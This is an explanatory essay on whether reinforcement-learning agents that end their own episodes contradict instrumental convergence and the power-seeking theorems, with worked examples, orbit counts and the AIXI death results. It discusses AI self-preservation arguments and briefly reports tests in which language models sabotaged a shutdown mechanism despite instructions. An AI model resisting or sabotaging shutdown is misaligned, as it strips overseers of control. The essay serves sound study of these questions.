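# Do Agents That End Their Own Episodes Contradict the Power-Seeking Theorems?

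## Episodes, rewards and the claim that agents avoid being stopped

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Engineers use it to train programs that play games, control robots and carry out tasks on computers. Some of these agents are episode-ending agents, which stop their own run when they could have carried on, for example by walking off the edge of the map or steering into an enemy.

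Agents that end their own episodes seem to conflict with instrumental convergence, a well-known thesis about artificial intelligence. It holds that some means are useful for so many different goals that capable agents will tend to pursue them whatever their goals are. Staying in operation is the standard example, and much of the worry about AI systems resisting shutdown starts from it.

Perez's *Teaching Pac-Man the Value of Life* describes a small example of this awkwardness from a student project. The SparkDev AI team trained an agent to play Pac-Man, an arcade game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. The team rewarded the agent for eating pellets and ghosts, and punished it for getting caught by a ghost. They also punished it for living too long, because they wanted it to finish levels quickly. In the first test, the agent sat still until a ghost came into view and then ran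 straight at it. The program that controlled the ghosts had no routine for this, so Pac-Man chased a ghost across the map.

Perez does not give the sizes of the rewards, and this was a first training session, so we can't tell whether running at the ghost was the best play under those rewards or a half-learned habit. The agent also waited for the ghost to appear, which makes little sense if it was trying to save time. Still, the agent could have kept playing, and it ran at the ghost, which would end the game.

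### How stopping can pay

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. In Pac-Man, it includes the position of everything in the maze. An action moves the agent from one state to the next, sometimes partly by chance. The reward function assigns a number to each state, and those numbers fully define the agent's objective. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. An episode is one run, from a start state until the run stops. A terminal state is one that the agent cannot leave by any action, and it is the usual way to model death or shutdown.

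Rewards that come later usually count for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. An agent with γ = 0.9 is fairly patient, but at γ = 0.5 a reward three steps away counts for only an eighth of its full amount. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

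Three states, Maze, Prize and Over, are enough to show how an optimal policy can end its own episode. The agent starts in Maze, where every step brings a reward of −1 and it can either search or quit. If it searches, it reaches Prize with probability p and otherwise remains in Maze. Once in Prize, it stays and collects +1 at every step. If it quits, it goes to Over, which is terminal and brings 0 forever.

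At γ = 0.9, reaching Prize is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Quitting is worth −1, the cost of the step already spent in Maze, followed by nothing. The value V of a policy that always searches satisfies

V = −1 + 0.9 × [p × 10 + (1 − p) × V].

The two policies tie when V is also −1, which requires 10p − (1 − p) = 0, so p = 1/11. The optimal policy searches if the chance of finding the prize is higher than one in eleven and quits at once if it is lower.

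| Chance of finding the prize per step | Discount rate γ | Value of searching | Value of quitting | Optimal action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.9 | 2.86 | −1 | search |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | −3.79 | −1 | quit |
| 0.20 | 0.5 | −1.33 | −1 | quit |

The last row differs from the first only in its discount rate, which makes the prize too distant to be worth pursuing. The sign of the step reward matters even more. If the −1 in Maze were +1, quitting would never be optimal at any p, because every step outside Over would earn more than the zero inside it. A one-off penalty for dying moves the break-even point but does not remove it. If playing on loses more reward than the penalty, ending the episode is still the better policy.

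Irpan (2018), an engineer's critical survey of reinforcement learning, describes a real case with nearly this structure. A colleague was training an agent to navigate a room. The episode ended without a penalty if the agent walked out of bounds. Negative reward was plentiful and positive reward was hard to reach, so the agent learned to leave the room and finish with zero reward. Irpan acknowledges that the account is secondhand and has no video, but it is easy to believe because zero is better than a negative total.

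The zero reward after an episode ends is a convention. *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, treats the end as an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and which always gives a reward of zero. In one of the book's examples, the agent must keep a pole balanced, so the best policy delays the end for as long as possible. In another, the agent must get to the top of a hill quickly, so the best policy reaches the end in as few steps as possible. The second agent isn't troubling, because the end of its episode means success. But the learning algorithm receives only the rewards. If each step gives a reward of -1, and a summit and a cliff edge both end the episode at zero, the two differ for the algorithm only in how many steps away they are.

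### Survival as a means

The claim that agents avoid being stopped, which episode-ending agents seem to contradict, has two main sources. The first is *The Basic AI Drives*, in which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Self-protection is one of them. His standard illustration is a chess-playing robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, he explained that the robot plays no more chess once someone turns it off or destroys it. Any action that lets this happen therefore scores very low by the robot's own measure, so the robot will act to prevent it. The argument doesn't depend on how the robot was built, as long as it picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal.

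Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, restated the chess argument and added that it fails for what he called "perverse" goals, such as turning yourself off. He set these aside as irrelevant to most real systems. The Pac-Man team wanted an agent that cleared levels fast and had no perverse goal in mind.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and its usual wording. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that several instrumental values, things worth having as a means, would raise the chances of an agent's goal being realised for a wide range of final goals and situations. He concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is one such value. If an agent has a goal that extends some way into the future, then in many scenarios it can make success more likely by acting later. So it has a reason now to survive until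 then, even if it places no value on its own existence as such.

Bostrom's claim is more guarded than the popular versions. He writes that agents would care about survival "instrumentally to some degree", and under a fairly wide range of conditions rather than all of them. He also points out that a program that can copy itself exactly may have little reason to protect any particular copy. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a human inner urge. He notes that few would say a person has a drive to file a tax return, although filing one helps with many goals.

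Bostrom's sentence contains two claims, which Thorstad (2026) separates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The first, which he calls Goal Realization, is that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Bostrom's wording presents the second as a consequence of the first. Thorstad, a critic of the argument that AI systems will seek power over people, replies that the second claim needs its own argument, because an agent usually has several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it. He also mentions, without pressing the point, that the step from the first claim to the second often assumes that artificial agents have goals and optimise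 them, which may not be obvious.

The distinction matters for Pac-Man, where the verdict depends on what counts as the agent's goal. If the goal is to eat pellets, survival would have helped and the agent did not pursue it, so the first claim holds and the second fails. If the goal is the total reward, including the time penalty, survival may not have helped, and the agent would then fall outside the "wide range" that Bostrom had in mind. That would raise doubts about how wide the range is, but not about whether agents pursue what is useful to them.

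### The objection from evolution

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that the expectation of self-preserving machines rests on a confusion. They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and said that it does not supply the goal. Animals have survival instincts because they evolved by natural selection. AI systems did not, so LeCun and Zador argued that intelligence and survival are "decoupled" in them. They thought people expect otherwise because cleverness and dominance went together in human history. As a counterexample, they pointed to orangutans, which are among the most intelligent animals and live largely solitary lives in which the females do not seek dominance.

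Orangutans are evidence that intelligence can come without a desire for dominance, but not that it can come without a desire to survive. They still run from danger, and nobody has found an intelligent animal species that is indifferent to its own survival. This is expected on the view in question, since every animal is a product of selection. Studying animals therefore cannot settle whether a desire to survive would also arise without selection, but studying artificial agents might.

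Bostrom agrees with his critics on much of this. He warns against reading human passions into machines, and he holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. They disagree about whether a machine could seek survival as a means to its goals if nobody gave it survival as a goal. Omohundro had already answered the objection that his argument "only applies to evolved systems" by saying that it covers anything that tries to accomplish something, including companies and committees. Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning, still reasons this way. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), a reporter asked him whether the chatbot Claude has a survival instinct, and he replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it needs to survive. Because Hinton is describing survival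 as a means to other goals, an account of where instincts come from does not answer his argument.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* that the thesis relies on an ambiguity in the word "goal". He says evolved creatures have lasting goals that they carry from one situation to the next, whereas an engineered system's goals are conditional and limited in time, so it pursues them only while it is running and subject to further instructions. He observes that no chess engine resists being switched off just as it is about to deliver mate. The example neatly reverses Omohundro's robot, but it is a weak test because an ordinary chess engine can choose only among legal moves, none of which would keep it switched on.

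The discussion of the essay at Human Progress produced a better example, a drone instructed to find its target and blow itself up. One reader objected that such a drone must still keep itself intact until it arrives. Another cited tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, which ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen large language models. Some of the models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in certain set-ups up to 97% of the time, even when explicitly told to leave the mechanism alone. The reply was that the behaviour changes with the wording of the prompt and so looks like role-play, with no stable aim behind it. That may be right about motives, but Boudry's statement that today's language models are completely indifferent to shutdown is still hard to defend.

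Episode-ending agents seem to be better evidence for the evolutionary view than either the chess engine or the drone. Unlike the chess engine, they can act to prolong or end their run, and training exposes them to the results of both. They also have no instruction to destroy themselves, as the drone does. If pursuing almost any goal produced an interest in survival, we would expect to find that interest in a game where death forfeits all further points, but the agent in Irpan's story learned to leave the room instead.

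The thesis also has a mathematical form. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. An agent like Pac-Man, or a simulated wolf that ran into a rock, might count against the informal thesis, the theorems, or neither. The cases would damage the thesis only if they showed that survival serves far fewer goals than Bostrom supposed, or that capable agents commonly fail to pursue survival when it would serve their goals. A case against the theorems would have to satisfy their assumptions and contradict their conclusion. If ending the run was simply the best policy for an unusual set of rewards, the agents may be exceptions that both the thesis and the theorems allow. Deciding between these possibilities requires knowing what the theorems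 mean by "most" and what reward each agent was receiving when it stopped.

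## What the power-seeking theorems say about terminal states

Turner and colleagues explain their results with a small environment of eight states. The agent begins in a start state, from which it can go to a terminal state, the entry of a left room, or the entry of a right room. Each room has two more states, upper and lower, and the agent can move to either from the entry. It can never go back to the entry or the start.

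The right room offers slightly more freedom than the left. In the right room, the agent can stay in either state or move between them. In the left room, it can stay only in the lower state. It can move to the upper state, but its next move always takes it back down.

Turner and colleagues fix an environment that has no rewards of its own and ask which actions are optimal as the reward function varies over all possibilities. Their results therefore compare the many objectives an agent in that environment might have. They don't describe how often an agent with one objective takes a given action.

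### POWER

To measure how well placed an agent is to achieve whatever goal it turns out to have, Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state s at discount rate γ as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns from s, R(s) is the reward for s, and E is the average over a probability distribution over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that reward. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1 and puts it on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

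Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. In the terminal state the agent receives the same reward R at every step, so V* = R/(1 − γ). Subtracting R leaves γR/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives R again. The average of R is 1/2, so the terminal state has a POWER of 1/2 at every discount rate.

From the lower right state, the agent can settle in whichever of the lower and upper states has the higher reward. The state's POWER is therefore the expected value of the larger of two random draws, which is 2/3. The lower left state's POWER falls in between, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ = 0.9. An agent there can also choose between two states, but it can be in the upper one only every other step.

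These values depend on the distribution of rewards. If the distribution always puts a reward of 1 on the terminal state and 0 everywhere else, the terminal state has the highest POWER of any state. A general claim about what agents tend to do therefore needs a comparison that holds whatever reward distribution one starts from.

### What "most" means

Turner and colleagues make such a comparison using orbits. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions produced by permuting its rewards among the states.

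The reward function that gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the other seven has an orbit of eight members, one for each place to put the 1. An agent that maximises only its long-run average reward should end its run if the 1 is on the terminal state, enter the left room if it is on the upper or lower left state, and enter the right room if it is on the upper or lower right state. If the 1 is on the start or on one of the entries, the agent cannot stay there to collect it again, so all three actions have the same long-run average. Ending the run is therefore better for one member of the orbit, carrying on is better for four, and neither is better for the other three.

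Most reward functions favour option A over option B, in the sense of the theorems, if the following holds in every orbit:

number of members that favour A ≥ number of members that favour B.

A member of the orbit favours A if A is optimal under it and B is not. If the comparison is of POWER, it favours whichever state has more. The same definition covers an observer who is unsure of the agent's reward function, but the members of the orbit are then rearranged probability distributions. The results apply equally when the observer knows exactly which function the agent has.

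This sense of "most" is weaker than the everyday one because an even split is enough and ties count for neither side, but stronger because the inequality must hold in every orbit. An engineer who wants an agent that ends its run has to consider where to put the eight numbers, because choosing an unusual set of them does not get around the result.

The definition also counts every member of an orbit once, however odd that member looks. Turner and colleagues point out that people may be much more likely to specify some members than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The definition doesn't account for this, so a count of orbit members can't be used to predict how many real agents will behave in a certain way.

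### Keeping options open

Proposition 6.9 compares the left room with the right room. Swapping each state in the left room with its counterpart in the right (entry with entry, upper with upper, and lower with lower) turns every route through the left room into a route through the right room with the same timing, so the right room contains a copy of the left. The right room also has routes with no counterpart on the left, such as going to the upper state and staying there.

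Now take any reward function R under which going left is strictly better than going right. Let R* be the function that results from swapping the rewards in the same way. Then

best left under R* ≤ best right under R < best left under R ≤ best right under R*,

where "best left" means the highest total that the agent can earn by going left. The strict inequality in the middle is the starting assumption. The inequality before it holds because R* gives the left room the rewards that the right room had under R, but the left room has fewer routes for collecting them. The last inequality holds because R* gives the right room the left room's old rewards, and every old route for collecting them has a copy there.

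Going right is therefore strictly better under R*. The swap never turns two different functions into the same one, so within an orbit, each function that favours going left has its own partner that favours going right. This means that at least as many functions in the orbit favour going right as favour going left.

They can also be more numerous. If both upper states have a reward of 1 and every other state has 0, the swap changes nothing. Going right is better either way, because the agent can stay in the upper right state but can visit the upper left state only every other step.

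In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner gave an everyday example of the same structure. Before going shopping, you can ring a friend and either ask for a lift or say that you hate them. If you say you hate them, you can still do everything except get the lift, so asking leaves you with strictly more options.

The proposition covers every discount rate from 0 to 1, but it requires an exact copy, in which each step happens at the same time as in the original. The agent must also have no other way into the two rooms, since otherwise swapping their rewards could change the value of its other actions. The matching claim, that going right leads to more POWER, requires that the agent cannot return to the start after going left.

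The terminal state does not meet these conditions. An agent that chooses it arrives after one step and stays there. Neither room contains a copy of that route, because an agent that goes to a room must first pass through an entry where it cannot stay. In his exposition of the model, Thorstad says that going left ranks above shutdown for most reward functions at every discount rate. This claim is false and does not follow from the proposition.

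Suppose one state has reward −1, the rest have reward 0, and γ is any value strictly between 0 and 1. If the −1 is on the left entry or the lower left state, an agent in the left room cannot avoid it, so shutdown is optimal and going left is not. If the −1 is on the terminal state, going left is optimal and shutdown is not. In the other five cases both are optimal. Shutdown is therefore better than going left for two members of this orbit and worse for only one, so the inequality fails. Negative rewards on the way to a room lower the value of entering it, unless the agent ignores passing rewards.

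### Averages in the long run

The result about shutdown concerns average-optimal policies, which maximise the average reward per step over an unlimited future. Rewards from the first few steps don't affect this average, which depends only on the states the agent keeps visiting forever.

In the eight-state environment, the agent can end up in six ways. It can remain in the terminal state, stay in the lower left, alternate between the two left states, stay in the upper right, stay in the lower right, or alternate between the two right states. The last is never strictly best, because staying in the better of the two right states is at least as good. Turner and colleagues describe each outcome by the share of time the agent spends in each state, which they call a recurrent state distribution.

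Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these long-run outcomes. Suppose that swapping some pairs of states turns every outcome in the smaller set into an outcome in the larger one. Suppose also that no other outcome that is strictly best under some reward function involves any of the states in the two sets. Then most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set. The proof again uses the swap, and the second condition ensures that the swap does not affect the agent's other choices.

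This condition is much easier to satisfy than Proposition 6.9's, because the routes no longer have to match step by step. For example, an environment with three similar rooms has three similar sets of long-run outcomes, even if one room is further away than the others. In the eight-state case, the theorem ranks the right room above the left and each room above the terminal state.

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to any single state where the agent can stay forever, comparing it with everything else the agent could end up doing. If the agent can reach at least one other such state with certainty, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere other than the first state. If it can reach at least two others, it is not also true that most reward functions favour the first state, so the result is more than an even split.

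The proof for the terminal state uses a single swap. Suppose that, under some reward function, remaining in the terminal state is strictly better on average than every alternative. Swapping its reward with that of the lower right state gives the lower right state the higher reward of the two. The agent can stay there, so the terminal state is no longer optimal. As before, different functions have different partners, so the members that favour the terminal state cannot outnumber those that favour something else.

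Turner and colleagues are careful about what this implies for non-terminal states. A robot that can stand still in the middle of a room can usually stand still in other places too, so most reward functions do not favour standing in the middle forever. The robot may still walk through the middle on its way somewhere else. But it cannot pass through a terminal state, so if it should not end up there, it must never enter. A result about where agents end up therefore becomes a result about avoiding shutdown.

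### Counting the exceptions

The corollary is compatible with agents that end their run, as a reward vector from Thorstad's paper shows. The vector assigns 3 to the terminal state, 2 to the upper and lower left states, 1 to the upper and lower right states, and 0 to the start and the two entries. The long-run average reward is 3 in the terminal state, 2 in the left room and 1 in the right room, so the average-optimal policy shuts down at once.

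The eight rewards are one 3, two 2s, two 1s and three 0s. They have 8!/(2! × 2! × 3!) = 1,680 distinct arrangements, which form the orbit. In each arrangement, the average-optimal action is the one with the highest value. Ending the run is worth the reward on the terminal state. The right room is worth the larger of its upper and lower rewards. The left room is worth the larger of its lower reward and the mean of its upper and lower rewards.

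| Reward on the terminal state | Arrangements | Ending strictly best | Ending tied for best | Something else strictly better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 210 | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 420 | 108 | 122 | 190 |
| 1 | 420 | 3 | 27 | 390 |
| 0 | 630 | 0 | 0 | 630 |
| Total | 1,680 | 321 | 149 | 1,210 |

Ending is always best when the terminal state has the 3. When it has a 2, ending is strictly best only if the agent cannot make good use of the 3 and the other 2. Both must then lie on the start, an entry or the upper left state, which allows 4 × 3 = 12 placements. The two 1s and three 0s can fill the other five states in 10 ways, giving 120 arrangements. In 12 of these, the 3 is on the upper left and a 1 is on the lower left, so alternating between those states averages 2 and ties with ending. That leaves 108 arrangements in which ending is strictly best.

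In the three cases where a terminal reward of 1 is strictly best, the 3 and both 2s are on the start and the entries, where the agent can collect each at most once. The other 1 is on the upper left, and every place where the agent could settle instead of terminating has a reward of 0.

The agent should therefore definitely end its run under 321 of the 1,680 reward functions (19%) and definitely carry on under 1,210 (72%). Among those 1,210, the right room alone is best in 681 cases, the left room alone in 417, and the two rooms tie in 112. The corollary holds comfortably in this orbit. The 321 functions for which ending the run is optimal are predicted exceptions, so an agent that optimises one of them and shuts itself down is consistent with the theorem.

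The swapping argument also limits how common such exceptions can be. The agent can stay in four states: the terminal state, the lower left, the upper right and the lower right. If ending is strictly best under some arrangement of rewards, there are three ways to swap the terminal state's reward with that of another of these states, and each produces an arrangement in which ending is not optimal.

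No two originals can produce the same new arrangement, because the swap can always be undone. Whichever of the four states now has the highest reward must be the one that was swapped. Ending is therefore strictly best in at most a quarter of any orbit, or 420 arrangements here. If the agent could settle in a thousand different states, the limit would be one in a thousand.

Turner and colleagues thought that more complex environments probably create stronger incentives of this kind, but they left the general question open. The argument above is enough to show that complexity has this effect for a single terminal state and average reward. But it does not limit how often ending the run ties for best, and such ties can be very common. If the reward is −1 in one state and 0 everywhere else, ending the run ties for best in seven of the eight arrangements.

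### Pac-Man without its score

Turner and colleagues also apply Corollary 6.14 to Pac-Man. They keep the movement rules and the ghosts but remove the usual score, so that any reward function over the game's states is possible. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a terminal state that displays "game over" and the final position of everything in the maze. In their example, a ghost is just to the left, so going left leads to a single final screen, while the other directions keep thousands of long-run outcomes reachable. For most reward functions, it is therefore average-optimal not to go left.

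The swap also works here. Suppose an agent gets its highest reward from the screen that shows it dying to this ghost now. On AXRP, Turner suggested swapping that reward with the reward for a screen where Pac-Man dies on level 53. An agent with the new reward function has to survive 52 levels to get its highest reward. There are many such later screens to swap with, but only one screen for dying here and now.

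The result depends on how the model represents the end of the game. Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast, asked what would happen if the game always finished on the same screen, with no score or maze on display. Turner replied that average-optimal policies would not necessarily tend to keep the agent alive. If every game eventually ends on that screen, every policy has the same long-run average reward, and dying immediately is as good as dying on level 53. Filan thought this made such far-sighted agents a poor model of what a smart agent would do. Turner agreed and suggested considering agents that discount future reward slightly instead.

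The usual training convention, in which every ending leads to zero reward forever, is much closer to Filan's version. The rewards on all the final screens are the same, so they give the agent no reason to prefer one ending to another. Whether it should play on then depends on the reward it receives before the end, which the average-reward criterion leaves out. For agents trained this way, counting final screens is therefore of little use in determining whether dying early is optimal.

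The Pac-Man agent from the student project also had one specific reward function, with a penalty for time. The corollary compares that function with its rearrangements, so the result that most reward functions favour survival does not show that the students' function did.

### What the theorems do not claim

None of the results implies that every optimal agent avoids ending its run. Turner made the same point on AXRP with the example of an agent that gets a reward of 1 for dying and 0 for everything else, which should die immediately. Finding such agents, even a hundred of them, therefore does not contradict the theorems.

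The results also do not imply that very short-sighted agents avoid the terminal state. At γ = 0, an agent in the start state cares only about the reward in the next state, which can be the terminal state, the left entry or the right entry. Later rewards at most break ties. Of the 1,680 arrangements in the orbit of Thorstad's vector, each of these states has strictly the highest reward of the three in 470, and the other 270 arrangements have a tie for the highest. The terminal state is therefore exactly as attractive as either entry, and the options beyond an entry matter only when they break a tie.

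Between γ = 0 and the long-run average, whether an agent avoids the terminal state depends on the rewards and on γ. If some alternative has a strictly higher long-run average reward than the terminal state, an agent with γ close enough to 1 will also avoid the terminal state, but how close γ must be depends on the reward function. In the earlier example with the Maze and the Prize, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.5 made quitting optimal. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes smoothly as γ approaches 1, and leave the corresponding question about optimal actions for γ near 1 to future work.

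The theorems also do not imply that agents avoid terminal states as such. In the Pac-Man example, an average-optimal agent avoids dying now because that would rule out so many other outcomes, many of which are themselves "game over" screens on later levels.

With more terminal states, the same mathematics would give the opposite result. Suppose the start state led to a choice of three terminal states instead of one. The right room has only two states in which the agent can stay, so by Theorem 6.13, most reward functions would favour ending the run over going into the right room.

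The action that seeks POWER is also not always the optimal one. On AXRP, Turner compared this to having a device that can teleport you anywhere on Earth except one place. You could spend a moment upgrading it to reach that last place, which would increase what you are able to do, but for almost any destination it is better to leave at once.

The proof of this, in an appendix to the paper, uses a small environment where the agent chooses between going north and going northeast. Going north leads to a state that offers three long-run outcomes, while going northeast leads to a state that offers only two of those three. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, the POWER of the northern state is 3/4, the expected maximum of three draws, and that of the northeastern state is 2/3, the expected maximum of two. Yet going north is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. With a probability of 2/3,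 the best outcome is one that both states offer, and going northeast is optimal because going north is a detour.

The detour is possible because the two actions lead to overlapping sets of outcomes. When the sets don't overlap and one contains a copy of the other, the action leading to the larger set tends to be optimal and to give the agent more POWER. Shutdown usually leads to a separate set of outcomes, because an agent in a terminal state cannot reach any other state.

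These results all assume finitely many states and actions, and an agent that can fully observe its current state. The symmetry must also be exact, and random events can easily break it if they affect one part of an environment but not another. Turner said on AXRP that he expected a tiny change in the probabilities to weaken the conclusions only slightly, but he had not proved this.

Finally, the original theorems apply only to agents that follow an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal, even when they outperform people. They still expect their main conclusions to generalise, and later theorems relax the assumption of optimality. An agent that ends its run because it has learned badly neither confirms nor refutes the original theorems.

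## When ending is worth zero: an ideal agent and imitation learners

A badly trained agent is a poor test of theorems about optimal ones. A better test would be an agent that knows its environment perfectly, follows the best policy available and still ends its own run. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes such an agent and proves that it avoids certain death when its rewards are positive and seeks it when they are negative.

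### Death as the absence of percepts

The agent is a variant of AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of a general learner. At each step, AIXI picks an action and receives a percept (an observation and a reward). It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the actions with the highest expected total discounted reward. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers use it to prove theorems about very capable agents.

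Some of these programs stop producing output at some point, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to the possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. After a history h and an action a, that chance is

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ P(e | h, a),

where the sum runs over every possible next percept e. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, the agent has a 3% chance of dying at that step. Death means only that no further percept arrives. The agent cannot act again either, because its policy is a rule that takes a history ending in a percept and returns an action.

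In the power-seeking theorems, by contrast, an agent that has been shut down sits in a terminal state and collects that state's reward at every step. Theorem 5 of Martin and colleagues proves that the two descriptions are equivalent if the terminal reward is zero. Given an environment in which percepts can stop, one can build a second by adding a "death percept" that carries a reward of 0, appears with probability L(h, a) and then repeats forever. All other percepts keep their old probabilities. The steps before death contribute the same amount to a policy's value in both environments, and the steps from death onwards add nothing, so every policy has the same value in both. An agent that maximises value therefore behaves the same way in both, and in the first it acts as if death were worth zero even though no reward for death was specified.

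Theorems 7 and 8 concern AIμ, the variant of AIXI that knows its true environment from the start. For this agent, an action that leads to certain death has a value of 0 because no further reward is possible.

In Theorem 7, all rewards are zero or positive. Martin and colleagues assume that at least one available action has a nonzero value, since otherwise the agent has no interesting decision to make. With no negative rewards, that value must be positive and therefore higher than the value of certain death, so the agent will not take the fatal action.

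In Theorem 8, all rewards are negative, so any action that leaves some chance of another percept has a negative value. Certain death has a value of zero, which is higher, so the agent takes a fatal action as soon as one is available.

Theorem 7 covers only certain death, and an agent with positive rewards may still risk dying. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example with two actions. The safe action brings a reward of 1, and the dangerous one brings a reward of 2, but half the time the run ends before that reward arrives. If a reward at step t counts for 2^−t of its full amount, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. If the dangerous action's reward were more than 3, the agent would take the risk at every step and would probably be dead within a few steps.

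### Shifting the rewards

Subtracting 1 from every reward turns a scale from 0 to 1 into a scale from −1 to 0. In a problem that never ends, this doesn't change which policy is best, because every policy loses the same total, 1/(1 − γ).

If death stays at zero, the loss depends on how long the agent lives. A policy that survives for T steps loses

1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1) = (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ),

which grows with T. The subtraction has become a charge for each step of survival. Consider an agent with γ = 0.9 that earns 0.6 at every step for as long as it lives.

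| Rewards | Value of living forever | Value of dying at once | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 6 | 0 | live |
| 1 subtracted while alive, death still at 0 | −4 | 0 | die |
| 1 subtracted everywhere, including after death | −4 | −10 | live |

In the last row, living is ahead by 6, as in the first. The middle row reverses only because death stays at zero. Death is the worst outcome for the agent when rewards range from 0 to 1, as they usually do, and the best when they range from −1 to 0. Martin and colleagues therefore describe the reward range as a setting that controls the agent's drive to preserve itself, and tentatively suggest using it as a safety device.

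The same reversal occurs in trained agents. Many learning algorithms estimate a state's value as the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, which they set to zero if the episode has ended. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, tested this on a simulated double pendulum that the agent must keep upright. The task normally gives a reward of up to 10 per step. Kobayashi also trained agents with 10 subtracted from every reward, which makes the rewards negative and, in theory, should leave the best policy unchanged.

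With the original rewards, two learning algorithms reached average scores of about 5,500 and 8,700 in one simulator. With the shifted rewards, both scored about 36 on the original scale, roughly four steps' worth of reward. The standard deviation across the twelve agents trained with each algorithm was at most 0.1. Failed learning usually produces much more scatter, so these agents all seem to have learned to fall over as quickly as possible.

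Kobayashi then tried a real robot with five joints, which hung from a bar and had to swing with its joints in step. The rewards were always negative, and the episode ended if any motor drew more than one ampere. With the value after ending set to zero, the robot learned to overload a motor as fast as it could. Kobayashi ran only three trials per method, but the result fits the simulations. In both experiments, ending early was a good policy given the rewards Kobayashi had specified and the value of zero that the software assigned after ending.

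Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability in AIXI has anything to do with death. It may only mean that one of AIXI's hypotheses has stopped making predictions, and they know of no strong argument that this tends to coincide with a real chance of dying. They instead treat the missing probability as complete ignorance about what comes next, and assume the worst. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst case is zero forever, and the agent behaves as it does in Theorem 7. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the worst case is −1 forever, so the agent has no reason to seek the actions it seeks in Theorem 8. Subtracting a constant from the rewards therefore no longer changes its behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone does not justify such pessimism.

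This objection applies mainly to AIXI, whose probabilities are guesses. AIμ knows its environment, so when it assigns zero probability to further percepts, the run is about to stop. But even for AIμ, someone has to choose the value of a finished run, and that value need not be zero.

AIXI also differs from AIμ in having to learn how dangerous its environment is. It never observes its own death, so each risk it survives makes it more confident that there was no risk. Martin and colleagues prove that, along the path it takes, its estimate of the chance of death shrinks towards zero even in a dangerous environment. So the result that negative rewards lead straight to a fatal action applies to AIμ, which already knows which actions are fatal.

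### What a fixed zero does to "most"

AIμ with negative rewards is optimal for its reward function, so it contradicts the power-seeking theorems only if that function is in the majority of its orbit. The eight-state environment of Turner and colleagues shows whether such a function is in the majority. If the terminal state has a reward of 0 and the other seven states have −1, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward should end its run at once.

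Subtracting 1 from every reward, including the terminal one, turns the earlier orbit with a single 1 and seven 0s into this one. So the count is the same, with one member in favour of ending, four against and three ties, and the function is a predicted exception. Counting over whole orbits gives the same answer wherever zero lies on the scale.

But engineers who follow the zero convention use only the orbit members that assign 0 to the terminal state.

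| Rewards to distribute | Members of the orbit considered | Ending strictly best | Carrying on strictly better | Tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One 0 and seven −1s | All 8 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| One 0 and seven −1s | The 1 with a terminal reward of 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One 1 and seven 0s | All 8 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| One 1 and seven 0s | The 7 with a terminal reward of 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

The proof that ending is suboptimal for most reward functions works by swapping the terminal state's reward with that of another state. If the terminal reward must stay at 0, the swap usually produces a function that isn't allowed. The theorem still holds for the whole orbit (all the functions that permuting the states' rewards can produce), but it doesn't apply to the subset engineers use, in which the terminal reward is 0. Ending can be optimal for every function in that subset or for none of them.

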